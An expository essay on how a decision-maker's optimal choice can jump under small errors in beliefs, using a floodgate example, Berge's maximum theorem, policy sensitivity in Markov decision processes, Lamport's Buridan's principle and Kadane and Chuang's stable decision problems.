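# Continuity of an agent's choices under small errors in its world model

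## Beliefs, expected utility and choosing the best option

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should depend on what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that picks among options, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Under expected utility theory, the dominant version, an agent should average how good each option's possible results are, giving more weight to the more probable ones, and take the option with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or fitting means to ends. The entry also sets out four challenges to the theory: infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

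An agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility can act very differently on two beliefs that nearly agree. A dam operator might leave a gate shut if they put the chance of a flood at 9%, but open it if they put the chance at 11%. Hardly anyone knows the chance of a flood to within two percentage points, so one might wonder whether there is something wrong with the operator or the rule.

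### States, options and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, describes a decision in terms of states, acts and outcomes. States are facts outside the agent's control, such as whether it rains. Acts are the agent's options. An outcome is the result of an act in a given state.

An agent's belief, or world model, consists of the probabilities it assigns to the states and to the results of its actions. Decision theorists often interpret these probabilities as degrees of confidence, though the mathematics works equally well if they are objective chances or the confidence that the evidence supports. The model is in error when the agent's confidence differs from the objective chance or from what the evidence supports. For example, an operator might be 9% confident of a flood when the evidence supports 11%.

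The utility of an outcome is a number for how good it is to the agent. A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine the best choice, as the encyclopedia's umbrella example shows. A walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella 5, and staying dry without one 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, at 4.4 against 4. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no choice.

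The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived such numbers from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday, Amsterdam least, and Bangkok somewhere in between. If a sure trip to Bangkok seems exactly as good to them as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a similar result for belief, showing that preferences which satisfy certain axioms determine a unique set of probabilities. An agent's choices may therefore imply probabilities that it has never written down.

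### The floodgate

An operator controls a floodgate above some farmland. Opening it costs 10 for certain. Leaving it closed costs 100 if a flood comes and nothing otherwise. Write *p* for the operator's probability of a flood. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over the states, of each state's probability times the utility of the outcome there:

EU(open) = *p* × (−10) + (1 − *p*) × (−10) = −10

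EU(closed) = *p* × (−100) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = −100*p*

(Opening the gate does not make a flood any likelier, and is no evidence of one, so the same *p* belongs in both lines. Decision theorists disagree about which probability to use when an act does carry news about the state, but the floodgate stays clear of that dispute.)

| Flood probability *p* | Value of opening | Value of leaving closed | Best option |
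|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −10 | −5 | leave closed |
| 0.09 | −10 | −9 | leave closed |
| 0.10 | −10 | −10 | tie |
| 0.11 | −10 | −11 | open |
| 0.20 | −10 | −20 | open |

Meteorologists call this problem the cost-loss model. *Predictability and economic value*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, traces it to Ångström in 1922. A precaution is worth taking once the probability of the bad event exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents, here 10/100 = 0.10.

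The argmax of a function is the input at which the function reaches its highest value. The rule "take an option with the highest expected utility" is therefore called the argmax rule, and an agent that follows it is a maximizer. A tie is a belief at which two or more options share the highest expected utility, in which case the rule permits any of them.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each belief or situation, an action or a probability distribution over actions. Xu (2025) gives the general form of an optimal policy in *The Policy Cliff*, a study of how the best policy responds to changes in the rewards used to train language models. A policy is optimal if, in each situation, it gives probability only to the best actions. The best action for the floodgate is "closed" below 0.10 and "open" above it, and the two are equally good at exactly 0.10. Two maximizers' policies can therefore differ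 only at 0.10, where one might open the gate and another toss a coin.

### Measuring the distance between beliefs and between policies

Judging whether a small error in an agent's beliefs caused a large change in its behaviour requires a way to measure differences in both. Total variation distance can measure both. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the standard definition, which is the largest absolute difference (strictly, the least upper bound) between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

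TV(*P*, *Q*) = sup over events *E* of |*P*(*E*) − *Q*(*E*)|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no possible outcome in common. With only two states, it is the difference in *p*. For example, the beliefs *p* = 0.09 and *p* = 0.11 differ by 0.02 on both "flood" and "no flood", so they are 0.02 apart.

The distance is slightly less obvious when there are more states. Suppose a flood can be minor or severe, and one belief assigns probabilities of 0.90 to dry, 0.06 to a minor flood and 0.04 to a severe one, while another assigns 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. The probability of each kind of flood differs by only 0.01, but the probability of a flood of either kind differs by 0.02, which is the distance. Halving the sum of the absolute differences over the states gives the same answer: (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.02. Statisticians also use other measures of closeness,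 and an error that is small by one measure can be large by another.

Under this measure, the policies "certainly closed" and "certainly open" are at distance 1, the maximum. An operator who opens the gate with probability 0.4 is at distance 0.2 from one who opens it with probability 0.6. The measure ignores how similar actions are. This doesn't matter when there are only two actions, but if the gate can also be partly open, the distance from "certainly closed" to "certainly open by a centimetre" is the same as the distance from "certainly closed" to "certainly wide open".

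### Continuity, jumps and the Lipschitz constant

A function is continuous at a point if keeping the input close enough to that point keeps the output as close as desired to its value there. The value of leaving the gate closed, −100*p*, is continuous at the tie, where *p* = 0.10 and the value is −10. Keeping *p* within 0.01 of 0.10 keeps the value within 1 of −10, and keeping *p* within 0.001 keeps it within 0.1. Any other tolerance can be met in the same way.

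The maximizer's policy fails the test at the same point, because it jumps at 0.10. No range of beliefs around 0.10 is narrow enough to keep the policy from changing by 0.5 or more, since every such range contains beliefs at which the gate stays shut and beliefs at which it opens. At any other belief, a small enough error has no effect on the choice, so the policy is continuous there. At 0.09, for example, any error smaller than 0.01 leaves the gate closed.

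The maximizer's policy is infinitely sensitive to *p* in the sense that it has no finite Lipschitz constant. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. The value of leaving the gate closed, −100*p*, has a constant of 100, so an error of 0.02 in *p* shifts it by 2. Moving *p* from 0.09 to 0.11 changes the maximizer's policy by 1, a ratio of 1/0.02 = 50. The ratio is 500 from 0.099 to 0.101 and 5,000 from 0.0999 to 0.1001, and it grows without limit as the interval around 0.1 shrinks.

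A different operator never opens the gate when *p* is below 0.05, always opens it when *p* is above 0.15, and in between opens it with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1. Moving *p* from 0.09 to 0.11 raises the probability of opening from 0.4 to 0.6. This change is 10 times the change in *p*, and no pair of beliefs gives a higher ratio.

Continuity is a weak requirement unless it comes with a bound on how fast the policy can change. If that ramp ran only from 0.0999 to 0.1001, the policy would still be continuous, with a constant of 5,000, but nobody watching the gate could tell it from a jump. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore require that a learning algorithm's distribution over actions move by at most *n* times as much as its belief, with both movements measured in total variation distance. A maximizer controlling the floodgate fails this condition for every *n*.

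### The continuity axiom, and steadiness over time

An agent can satisfy expected utility theory's "continuity" axiom and still switch abruptly between options when its probabilities change slightly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the axiom, if *B* is at least as good as *A*, and *C* at least as good as *B*, then there is some probability *p* at which a gamble that yields *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise is exactly as good as *B*. Let *A* be a flood behind a closed gate, *B* an open gate, and *C* a closed gate in dry weather. Leaving the gate closed is then a gamble between *A* and *C*, and the axiom requires a value of *p* at which the operator is indifferent between leaving it closed and opening it. That value is 0.10, and the maximizer's choice jumps there. The axiom constrains how an agent rates gambles, and those ratings can vary smoothly even when the choice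 based on them jumps.

Some people reject the axiom because they feel that no chance of death, however tiny, is worth accepting for $10. The encyclopedia answers that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which means accepting that gamble. But suppose an operator would accept any certain loss to avoid even the smallest chance of a flood. This operator opens the gate at every *p* above zero and leaves it closed at zero. The choice still jumps, now at *p* = 0, where a change of one in a billion reverses the action. Simchowitz and colleagues use a rule of this form as their example of an algorithm that is not robust. It always takes a particular action if its initial belief gives any nonzero probability to a world where that action is best.

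In robotics, smoothness often means that actions change little from one moment to the next. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this temporal smoothness and distinguish it from spatial smoothness, which is low sensitivity to small changes in the input in any direction. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) writes both as Lipschitz conditions. The temporal condition compares actions at successive time steps, and the spatial one compares actions at similar states, whether or not the robot ever passes from one to the other. The sensitivity of an agent's choices to its beliefs is related to the spatial condition, with beliefs in place of the robot's sensor readings.

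The floodgate example shows the difference between a policy that is continuous in the operator's beliefs and behaviour that is steady over time. If the operator's probability over four days runs 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.09, a maximizer never moves the gate, even though its policy has a jump. If the probability instead rises overnight from 0.04 to 0.16, the operator with the gentle ramp goes from certainly keeping the gate closed to certainly opening it, because the belief itself changed abruptly.

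If a policy is insensitive to its inputs, its actions change slowly whenever those inputs do. Ahn and colleagues show that actions change no faster than the policy's sensitivity times the combined speed of the changes in the true state and in the sensor noise. Inferring insensitivity from steady actions takes an extra assumption. Ahn and colleagues prove that penalizing step-to-step changes in action also limits how far actions differ between states that lead to the same next state, but they note that this implies similar actions in nearby states only if nearby states tend to share possible next states. In their experiments, the penalty alone did make policies less sensitive to small input changes.

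### Is a jump a defect?

Operations researchers have long asked how a choice like the operator's should respond to errors in *p*, and whether a jump like the one at 0.10 is a problem. *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, published in *Operations Research*, starts from the premise that anyone who maximizes expected utility has to analyse how the decision varies with the probability estimates, and suggests a way to choose when that sensitivity is high.

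If *p* is correct, the jump looks harmless. The maximizer gets the best available value at every belief, whereas the operator with the ramp leaves the gate closed 40% of the time at *p* = 0.11, which is worse by that operator's own utilities. Xu also holds that abrupt shifts are "not inherently undesirable". When a language model's possible answers receive nearly equal reward, a small bonus for correct formatting or a small penalty for wordiness can shift the whole policy towards the behaviour its designers want.

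An action halfway between two sensible ones can be worse than either. A half-open floodgate, for example, may waste the water and still let the farms flood. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) argues that no continuous mechanism can be guaranteed to turn an input with a continuous range of values into a discrete decision within a bounded time. The argument begins with Buridan's ass, which in philosophical legend starves midway between two bales of hay. Lamport assumes that the ass is a physical mechanism, so its position at any later time is a continuous function of where it started. If it starts at either bale, it stays there, so for any deadline some starting points leave it stuck in between. Similarly, when a driver must either cross a railway line or wait, some arrival times leave the car on the track when the train comes.

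Lamport's principle also implies that a physical machine's response can be very steep but never a perfect jump. A policy that varies the *probability* of opening the gate avoids a half-open gate by design, because each random draw calls for the gate to be fully open or fully shut. The device that carries out the draw is still subject to the principle, but Lamport notes that in well-designed circuits the chance of remaining undecided shrinks exponentially with the time allowed.

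The case against the jump rests on *p* being an estimate. Suppose the operator estimates *p* by counting how often floods followed similar conditions. Near *p* = 0.10, the standard error of this estimate over *N* independent occasions is about 0.3/√*N*, so *N* has to be about 900 for the difference between 0.09 and 0.11 to reach two standard errors. Few rivers have that many occasions on record. Which side of 0.10 the estimate falls on may then be mostly luck, but the maximizer will act on it as decisively as if the chance of a flood were 0 or 1.

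## Why the best option can change abruptly

A maximizer in charge of the floodgate switches from leaving it closed to opening it at a flood probability of 0.10, although neither option's value jumps there. Claude Berge's maximum theorem (1959) explains how this can happen. Under fairly mild conditions, the value of the best option varies continuously with the agent's belief, but the set of options with this value can suddenly lose members.

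### Berge's maximum theorem

For the floodgate, the best attainable value at flood probability *p* is

V(*p*) = max(−10, −100*p*)

This value falls from 0 to −10 as *p* rises from 0 to 0.10, then stays at −10. Its graph has a corner at *p* = 0.10 but no gap.

The same holds for other decisions. Suppose a change in belief moves the value of every option by at most ε. Then the best value also moves by at most ε. It can't fall by more, because the option that used to be best loses at most ε, and it can't rise by more, because no option gains more than ε. But a different option may be best after the change.

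The set of best options is {closed} when *p* is below 0.10, {closed, open} at exactly 0.10, and {open} above it. Since its output is a set, continuity splits into two properties:

- **Upper hemicontinuity** rules out sudden gains. If a series of beliefs approaches *p*, and a series of options, each best at its own belief, approaches some option, then that option is best at *p* too.
- **Lower hemicontinuity** rules out sudden losses. Every option that is best at *p* must be the limit of options that are best at nearby beliefs, from whichever side those beliefs approach.

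The floodgate example has the first property, upper hemicontinuity, everywhere. Opening the gate is best at beliefs of 0.11, 0.101 and 0.1001, and it is still among the best options at 0.10. Leaving it closed is best at 0.09, 0.099 and 0.0999, and it is also among the best at 0.10. The second property, lower hemicontinuity, fails at the tie, because leaving the gate closed is among the best options at 0.10 but not at any belief above 0.10, however close. This is consistent with Berge's theorem, which guarantees only upper hemicontinuity.

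(It may seem that the set does gain a member when *p* goes from 0.09 to 0.10. But a small enough step from 0.09 never reaches 0.10. Upper hemicontinuity restricts what happens on leaving a belief, and an agent that leaves the tie can only lose options.)

The theorem requires the available options to form a compact set, as any finite set does, so that a best option exists. This set must also vary continuously with the belief. Otherwise, the best value can jump along with the choice. For example, if a regulation requires the operator to open the gate whenever *p* is 0.05 or more, the best permitted value drops from −5 to −10 as *p* reaches 0.05.

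### When choices come in sequence

An operator who sets the gate every morning faces a series of choices, each of which affects the water level on later days. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state (here its current situation, such as the water level), takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A reward *t* steps ahead counts for γ^*t* of its face value, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Write *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the highest expected total of discounted rewards that the agent can get if it takes action *a* in state *s*. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

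*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ × sum over next states *s′* of *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × max over *a′* of *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Xu considers small changes in the reward function *R*. If no reward changes by more than ε, then no value of *Q* changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). Let *D* be the largest change in *Q*. The reward term in the Bellman equation changes by at most ε, and the discounted future term by at most γ*D*, so *D* ≤ ε + γ*D*, and therefore *D* ≤ ε/(1 − γ). The values are thus Lipschitz in the reward, with constant 1/(1 − γ), which means they change continuously. The constant is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so the values can be quite sensitive to changes in reward when the agent gives substantial weight to the distant future.

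Xu then applies Berge's theorem in each state. If every state has only one best action under the current rewards and all nearby rewards, the best policy is continuous there. With finitely many actions it is constant, because a policy can't move gradually from one action to another. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) proves a similar result for environments whose rewards and transition probabilities drift together. If the best action in every state beats the second-best by some fixed amount, a small enough drift doesn't change the best policy.

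At a tie, Xu proves that the policy jumps. The obvious way to prove this would be to raise one reward slightly and follow the effects, but that reward may also feed into the values of many other actions. Xu works backwards instead:

1. Suppose actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ tie for best in some state, and the agent picks *a*₁. Add a small bump to *Q*, equal to ε for *a*₂ in that state, zero for the actions tied with it, and never more than ε anywhere.
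2. Rearrange the Bellman equation to find the rewards that would produce this new *Q*. They are *R*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ × (the expected best value in the next state).
3. Check that the new rewards are close to the old ones. They differ by at most ε(1 + γ).

Under the new rewards, *a*₂ is the only best action in that state. Its value is now ε higher than that of the actions it tied with, and the actions that were already worse gained no more than it did. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, so can the change in rewards that moves the agent from *a*₁ to *a*₂.

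Choosing evenly among tied actions reduces the jump but does not remove it. With *m* tied actions, each has probability 1/*m*. After the bump, *a*₂ has probability 1, so the policy has moved by (*m* − 1)/*m* in total variation distance, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten. Uneven splits have a worse worst case, because some action then has a probability below 1/*m*, and a bump in favour of that action moves the policy further.

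Xu is mainly interested in language models, whose actions are tokens (words or pieces of words) from a finite vocabulary. The jumps come from taking the maximum, not from any discontinuity in the reward, because every reward function on a finite set is continuous.

### From rewards to beliefs

Xu varies the rewards and keeps the transition probabilities fixed, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong world model has the probabilities wrong. The result carries over because beliefs affect the choice only through the same values. Suppose the agent's transition probabilities change from *P* to *P′*, and let *V′*(*s′*) be the best value attainable from state *s′* under the new belief. The agent then has exactly the values it would have had if it had kept its old belief and received the rewards

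*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ × sum over *s′* of [*P′*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) − *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)] × *V′*(*s′*)

Substituting these rewards into the Bellman equation cancels the old probabilities and leaves the new ones. So any change in belief is equivalent to some change in reward. That change in reward is at most γ times the total variation distance between the two beliefs, times the gap between the highest and lowest values of *V′*.

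Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea to measure the distance between two world models. They add the difference in reward to the differences in transition probabilities, weighting each transition difference by the discounted value of the state reached. A change in the probability of reaching a very valuable state may therefore add a lot to the distance, even though the same change would add nothing if the state were worth nothing. They prove that models close by this measure have close values.

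Belief errors can also build up faster than reward errors. The bound that Zhang and colleagues derive multiplies drift in the rewards by 1/(1 − γ), but drift in the transition probabilities by 1/(1 − γ)². Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every transition distribution is off by 0.01 in total variation. For γ = 0.9, values lie between 0 and 10, so the belief error amounts to a reward error of at most 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09, and the values are off by at most 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. For γ = 0.99, the same calculation allows an error of 99 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing, even though values are still continuous in the belief.

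Not every change in reward corresponds to a change in belief, so we still need to check that a small change in belief can break a tie. Suppose that in a single decision two options tie, but one does better than the other in some state of the world. Move a share δ of the agent's probability to that state, and scale the rest down. The tied part of the comparison still cancels, so the option that does better in that state now leads by δ times its advantage there. At the floodgate's tie, moving a share of 0.01 to "flood" raises *p* from 0.10 to 0.109. If a flood comes, opening the gate is 90 better than leaving it closed, so opening now leads by 0.9. The only ties that no change in belief can break are those between options that do equally well in every state, such as two identical gates side by side.

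### Why every deterministic rule has a jump

Any rule that picks a single action from a finite list, whether or not it maximizes, has a jump somewhere unless it always picks the same action.

In topology, a set is connected if it consists of a single piece. The possible flood probabilities, from 0 to 1, form a connected set, while the actions "open" and "closed" are two separate points. A continuous function from a connected set to a finite set must be constant, because changing from one value to another would require a jump.

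If a rule keeps the gate closed at *p* = 0 and opens it at *p* = 1, the operator can use repeated halving to find two beliefs, as close together as they like, at which the rule takes different actions. Whatever the rule does at *p* = 0.5, it takes different actions at the two ends of at least one half of the interval. The operator keeps that half and divides it again. After 20 rounds the two ends are less than a millionth apart, and the halving can continue indefinitely. The same method works with many states of the world, because a straight line of mixtures joins any two beliefs.

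An operator who opens the gate at 5% or above, to be on the safe side, moves the jump from 10% to 5%. Rounding doesn't remove the jump either. Suppose the operator rounds each forecast to the nearest 5% and opens the gate at 10% or more. The rounded beliefs are separate points, so the argument no longer applies to them, but it does apply to the rounding. A forecast of 7.4% becomes 5% and one of 7.6% becomes 10%, so the jump is now at 7.5%.

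### Buridan's principle

A policy is a mathematical rule, so it can be discontinuous. Lamport's argument about Buridan's ass, however, concerns the physical mechanism that has to carry out the policy.

If the ass's position at a given deadline varies continuously with its starting point, then for every position between the two bales, some starting point leaves the ass there. The ass therefore goes hungry from a whole range of starting points, not just one.

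At the railway crossing, the track likewise has width, so a range of arrival times leaves the car in the train's way. Drivers who arrive in this range start to cross, hesitate, and perhaps switch between brake and accelerator. Lamport thinks even a crossing gate only makes the accident less likely, since it could come down on a hesitating car and slow it enough to leave it in the train's path.

*On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais 2017, first written in 1976) gives the general proof. It assumes that the device's output over time depends continuously on its input, and that the possible inputs form a connected set, meaning that a continuous path joins any two of them. It also assumes that the outputs in which the device has decided by a given deadline do not form a connected set. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, so some inputs must lead to outputs in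 which the device has missed the deadline.

Adding a default action, a common first suggestion, does not solve the problem. If the driver is told to stop whenever they cannot decide, Lamport points out that they must then decide whether they are unable to decide, and this decision also depends on a continuous input. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* (Branicky, 1993) makes the same point about electronic devices that decide which of two signals came first. A third output meaning "I don't know" or "flip a coin" only adds another discrete output.

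Lamport argues that noise, another commonly proposed solution, does not rule out starvation. He grants that noise makes it impossible to starve the ass on purpose, just as tiny vibrations make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge. But if the ball lands at a random position, a random vibration is as likely to keep it on the edge as to push it off, so the ass may still starve by accident. Lamport and Palais treat noise as one more unpredictable input, which changes which inputs cause the delay but does not eliminate them.

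In 2008 a contributor to *The New York Times* suggested settling very close elections by a coin toss, to avoid disputes over the exact count. Lamport objects that this scheme has the same flaw, though he admits that vote counting is not exactly an instance of the principle. Presumably lawyers would then dispute whether the result was close enough for a toss. Similarly, if an operator tosses a coin whenever *p* is between 0.09 and 0.11, the probability of opening jumps by 0.5 at each edge of that range.

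The delay depends on how close the call is. Branicky describes an idealized device that distinguishes two signals ε seconds apart in a time proportional to ln(1/ε), and proves that no device of the kind he considers can do fundamentally better. Each tenfold reduction in the gap adds the same amount of time, which is why the problem is manageable in practice. Lamport reports that a cleverly designed test circuit can make a device that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds.

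### Is the continuity assumption sound?

All of this depends on the mechanism being continuous, and Branicky complains that many proofs take this for granted. A device with discrete outputs may well have a built-in jump, so its continuity needs a proof. He proves it for deterministic devices that obey ordinary differential equations and amplify their inputs only by a finite factor. But he also reports that some reasonable models that mix discrete and continuous variables allow perfectly reliable deciders. Lamport and Palais know of no general result for systems that obey partial differential equations.

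Even a quantum measurement with only discrete results, such as that of an electron's spin, may not provide a real jump between decisions. Lamport considers a device that sends an electron through magnets towards one of two detectors, so that its spin settles the decision. For the device to answer by a deadline, the electron must start in a limited region. By the uncertainty principle, its momentum is then unbounded, so there is some chance that it flies between the detectors and hits neither. Lamport says he has no general argument that every quantum device fails in this way.

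Lamport points out that an experiment could not settle the matter either, because no measurement of finite precision can show that something is continuous. He therefore takes the principle as a warning that some decisions will take far longer than expected, not as proof that they could take forever.

This dispute makes only a limited difference to an agent's choices. If mechanisms are continuous, a deterministic agent with a few separate options will sometimes decide too late. If some mechanisms can jump, the agent can always decide on time, but it follows from the topological argument that some small changes in its belief will then change its choice abruptly.

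### The ways out

An agent can avoid the jump by randomizing. The probability of opening the gate can take any value from 0 to 1, and these values form a connected set, so a policy can pass smoothly from one end to the other. The operator with the ramp between 0.05 and 0.15 does this. Tossing a coin only at the tie fails because the probability has to change gradually on both sides of it. The drawback of randomizing is that the operator sometimes takes the worse option. Xu proves that entropy regularization, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random, restores continuity with a similar drawback.

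Another approach is to make the actions divisible. Lamport remarks that someone who cannot choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each. But divisibility alone does not ensure that the best choice changes gradually. Suppose the gate can open by any fraction *a*, and both the cost of opening and the protection from flooding are proportional to *a*. The expected utility is then −10*a* − 100*p*(1 − *a*), which is linear in *a*, so the best choice still jumps from fully closed to fully open as *p* rises past 0.10.

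The jump disappears if the payoff curves downward. Let the cost of opening be 10*a*² instead, so that each additional bit of water released adds more to the cost than the last. The best fraction is now 5*p* up to *p* = 0.2, and 1 from there on. An operator who strictly maximizes the payoff opens the gate 45% of the way at *p* = 0.09 and 55% of the way at 0.11. *Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2025), a paper on continuous control, contains a general result of this type. If any blend of two available actions is also available, and the payoff curves downward strongly enough, the best action is unique and Lipschitz in the quantity that drives the choice. The constant is roughly the effect of that quantity on the payoff's slope, divided by the curvature. For the gate this is 100/20 = 5.

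Where the middle course is the worst one, smoothness can be dangerous. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied vehicles that must get around an obstacle in the middle of the road. Steering is divisible, but a policy that swerves left from the left side and right from the right side, and is continuous, must go straight ahead from somewhere near the centre. Zou and colleagues trained a policy that weighs several candidate manoeuvres and takes the one with the highest weight, so that it can jump between them. In simulation it got past the obstacle from the centre line and from a centimetre to either side, whereas continuous policies failed for a sliver of starting positions less than a centimetre wide. Random tests would rarely find a sliver that narrow. A real robot moving at 0.3 metres per second also hit the obstacle when it started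 from the centre under a continuous policy, and avoided it under the policy with a jump. (If Lamport is right, the robot's jump can't be perfect either, but the range of bad starting points may be far narrower.)

The agent can also take as long as it needs to decide. A driver heading for a tree can keep slowing down as they approach and stop before hitting it, though in theory they might then sit there forever. Similarly, computer designers let a circuit settle for a few more instructions before using its answer. This works only if waiting is safe. The dam operator's gate stays closed while they think, so in a flood, waiting has the same effect as choosing to keep it closed.

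Finally, the agent can accept a jump and choose where it falls. Always passing the tree on the right would avoid the jump entirely, but as Lamport notes, nobody would do that if the tree stood at the right-hand edge of the road. Zou and colleagues' policy has its jump near the middle of the road, where left and right are about equally good. A maximizer's jump also falls at a tie, where switching loses nothing by the agent's own estimate. That may not be the best place if the agent's beliefs are often near the tie. If forecasts for the river cluster around 0.10 and seldom come near 0.05, moving the threshold to 0.05 means that small errors will change the operator's decision less often, but the operator will open the gate on some days when leaving it closed would have been better.

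## When a small error in a belief is large for the decision

A maximizer's choice can also jump when no options tie. If it shifts even a little probability to a state where the stakes are high enough, its best option may change completely. How much an error matters to the decision therefore depends on the agent's utilities as well as on the probabilities.

### A small chance of an extreme state

Stanca (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Choice*, gives an example in which an agent picks a number *a*, then learns the state *s*, also a number, and receives utility −(*s* − *a*)². For instance, *s* could be how far next year's flood damage exceeds the usual amount, in millions of dollars, and *a* the extra money that a region sets aside for it. Expected utility then splits into two parts:

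EU(*a*) = −(variance of *s*) − (mean of *s* − *a*)²

The agent can affect only the second part, so the best act is the mean of *s*. If the variance is finite, this is the only best act.

Suppose the best act equals the mean of the belief, and that mean is 0. If a share 1/*n* of the belief moves to the state *n*², the new mean is (1 − 1/*n*) × 0 + (1/*n*) × *n*² = *n*. With *n* = 100, moving 1% of the belief moves the best act from 0 to 100.

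| *n* | Share of belief moved | State it moves to | New best act | Loss from acting on the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The act moves further as the change in belief gets smaller. The loss in the last column is the squared distance between the two means, so it is the same whichever belief is right.

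Setting aside $100 million for a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage may be sensible, but the region can hardly know whether the chance is real. Even if the 0.1% chance in the last row is real, a century of records has about a 90% probability of containing no such year.

Berge's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the expected utility of each act varies continuously with the belief. The expected utility of the act 0 doesn't, since it falls by about *n*³ (a million for *n* = 100) when the belief changes by 1/*n*.

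Stanca credits the example to *Stable Decision Problems*, by the statisticians Kadane and Chuang (1978). In an earlier version of the paper (1976), they moved the share 1/*n* only as far as the state *n*. The best act then moves only from 0 to 1 for every *n*, but the loss from using the wrong belief stays at 1 however small the error in probability becomes.

### Limits on utility

An error in probability can't have such effects if utility is bounded. Suppose that the best and worst possible utilities differ by *R*. Then for any option, and any two beliefs *P* and *Q*,

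|EU under *P* − EU under *Q*| ≤ *R* × TV(*P*, *Q*)

The beliefs *P* and *Q* agree on all but a share TV(*P*, *Q*) of the probability, and the part they agree on contributes equally to both average utilities. The averages differ most when the remaining share moves between the worst outcome and the best. In the floodgate example, utilities run from −100 to 0, so an error of 0.02 in the flood probability changes the value of any option by at most 2. The value of the best option also changes by at most 2, and the loss from acting on the wrong belief is at most twice that, or 4.

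Bounding the states is enough to prevent the problem in the flood damage example. If *s* must lie between −50 and 50, moving 1% of the probability changes the mean by at most 1. Kadane and Chuang make the same point about squared error, which causes the problem on the whole real line but not on a bounded, closed set of states.

The bound is less reassuring when *R* is very large. If one outcome has utility −1 billion and the rest are near zero, an error of one in a million in that outcome's probability can change an option's value by about 1,000. The bound also limits only changes in value, so it doesn't prevent the agent's choice from jumping at ties like the floodgate's.

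### Stable decision problems

Kadane and Chuang were interested in people who state their beliefs and utilities only approximately, as most people presumably do. They call a decision problem stable if small errors in either lead to little extra loss, even if the chosen act changes a lot.

Suppose an agent has a slightly wrong belief and a slightly wrong utility function, and picks any act within ε of the best according to them. The decision problem is strongly stable if the extra loss, judged by the true belief and utilities, goes to zero as the errors and ε do. It is weakly stable if this holds only for some particular way of picking the act. Kadane and Chuang prove that any problem that is stable against errors in belief alone is also stable against errors in both belief and utility, provided the errors in utility are uniformly small.

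Their main positive result is that a problem is strongly stable, whatever the agent believes, if utility is bounded and is continuous in the state uniformly over the possible acts. Squared error on the real line is never stable, but absolute error, |*s* − *a*|, is strongly stable whenever the expected loss is finite. The best act under absolute error is a median of *s*, so moving 1% of the belief to another state, however distant, moves the best act only to about the 50.5th percentile of the original belief.

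Kadane and Chuang show by counterexample that a penalty can be unsafe even if it grows no faster than the error. In their example, the penalty for setting aside too little is the full shortfall, and the penalty for setting aside too much is the excess, capped at 1. If 1% of the belief moves to a state 200 above the current act, raising the act by 200 reduces the expected penalty for shortfall by 0.01 × 200 = 2 and adds at most 1 to the expected penalty for excess, so the agent should raise it. By the same argument, a 0.1% chance of a state 2,000 above means the agent should raise the act by 2,000. An agent whose penalty for overreacting is small can therefore be very sensitive to small chances of disaster.

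### When the value is stable but the choice is not

Stanca calls a decision problem robust if the best attainable expected utility changes continuously with the belief. The problem is strongly robust if the best acts also change continuously, meaning that acts that are nearly best for nearby beliefs converge to an act that is best for the original belief.

Stanca proves that a decision problem is robust if outcomes are bounded, outcomes vary continuously with the state, and the available acts form a compact set. If there is also only one best act, the problem is strongly robust, so under the first three conditions a choice can jump only when two or more acts are tied for best.

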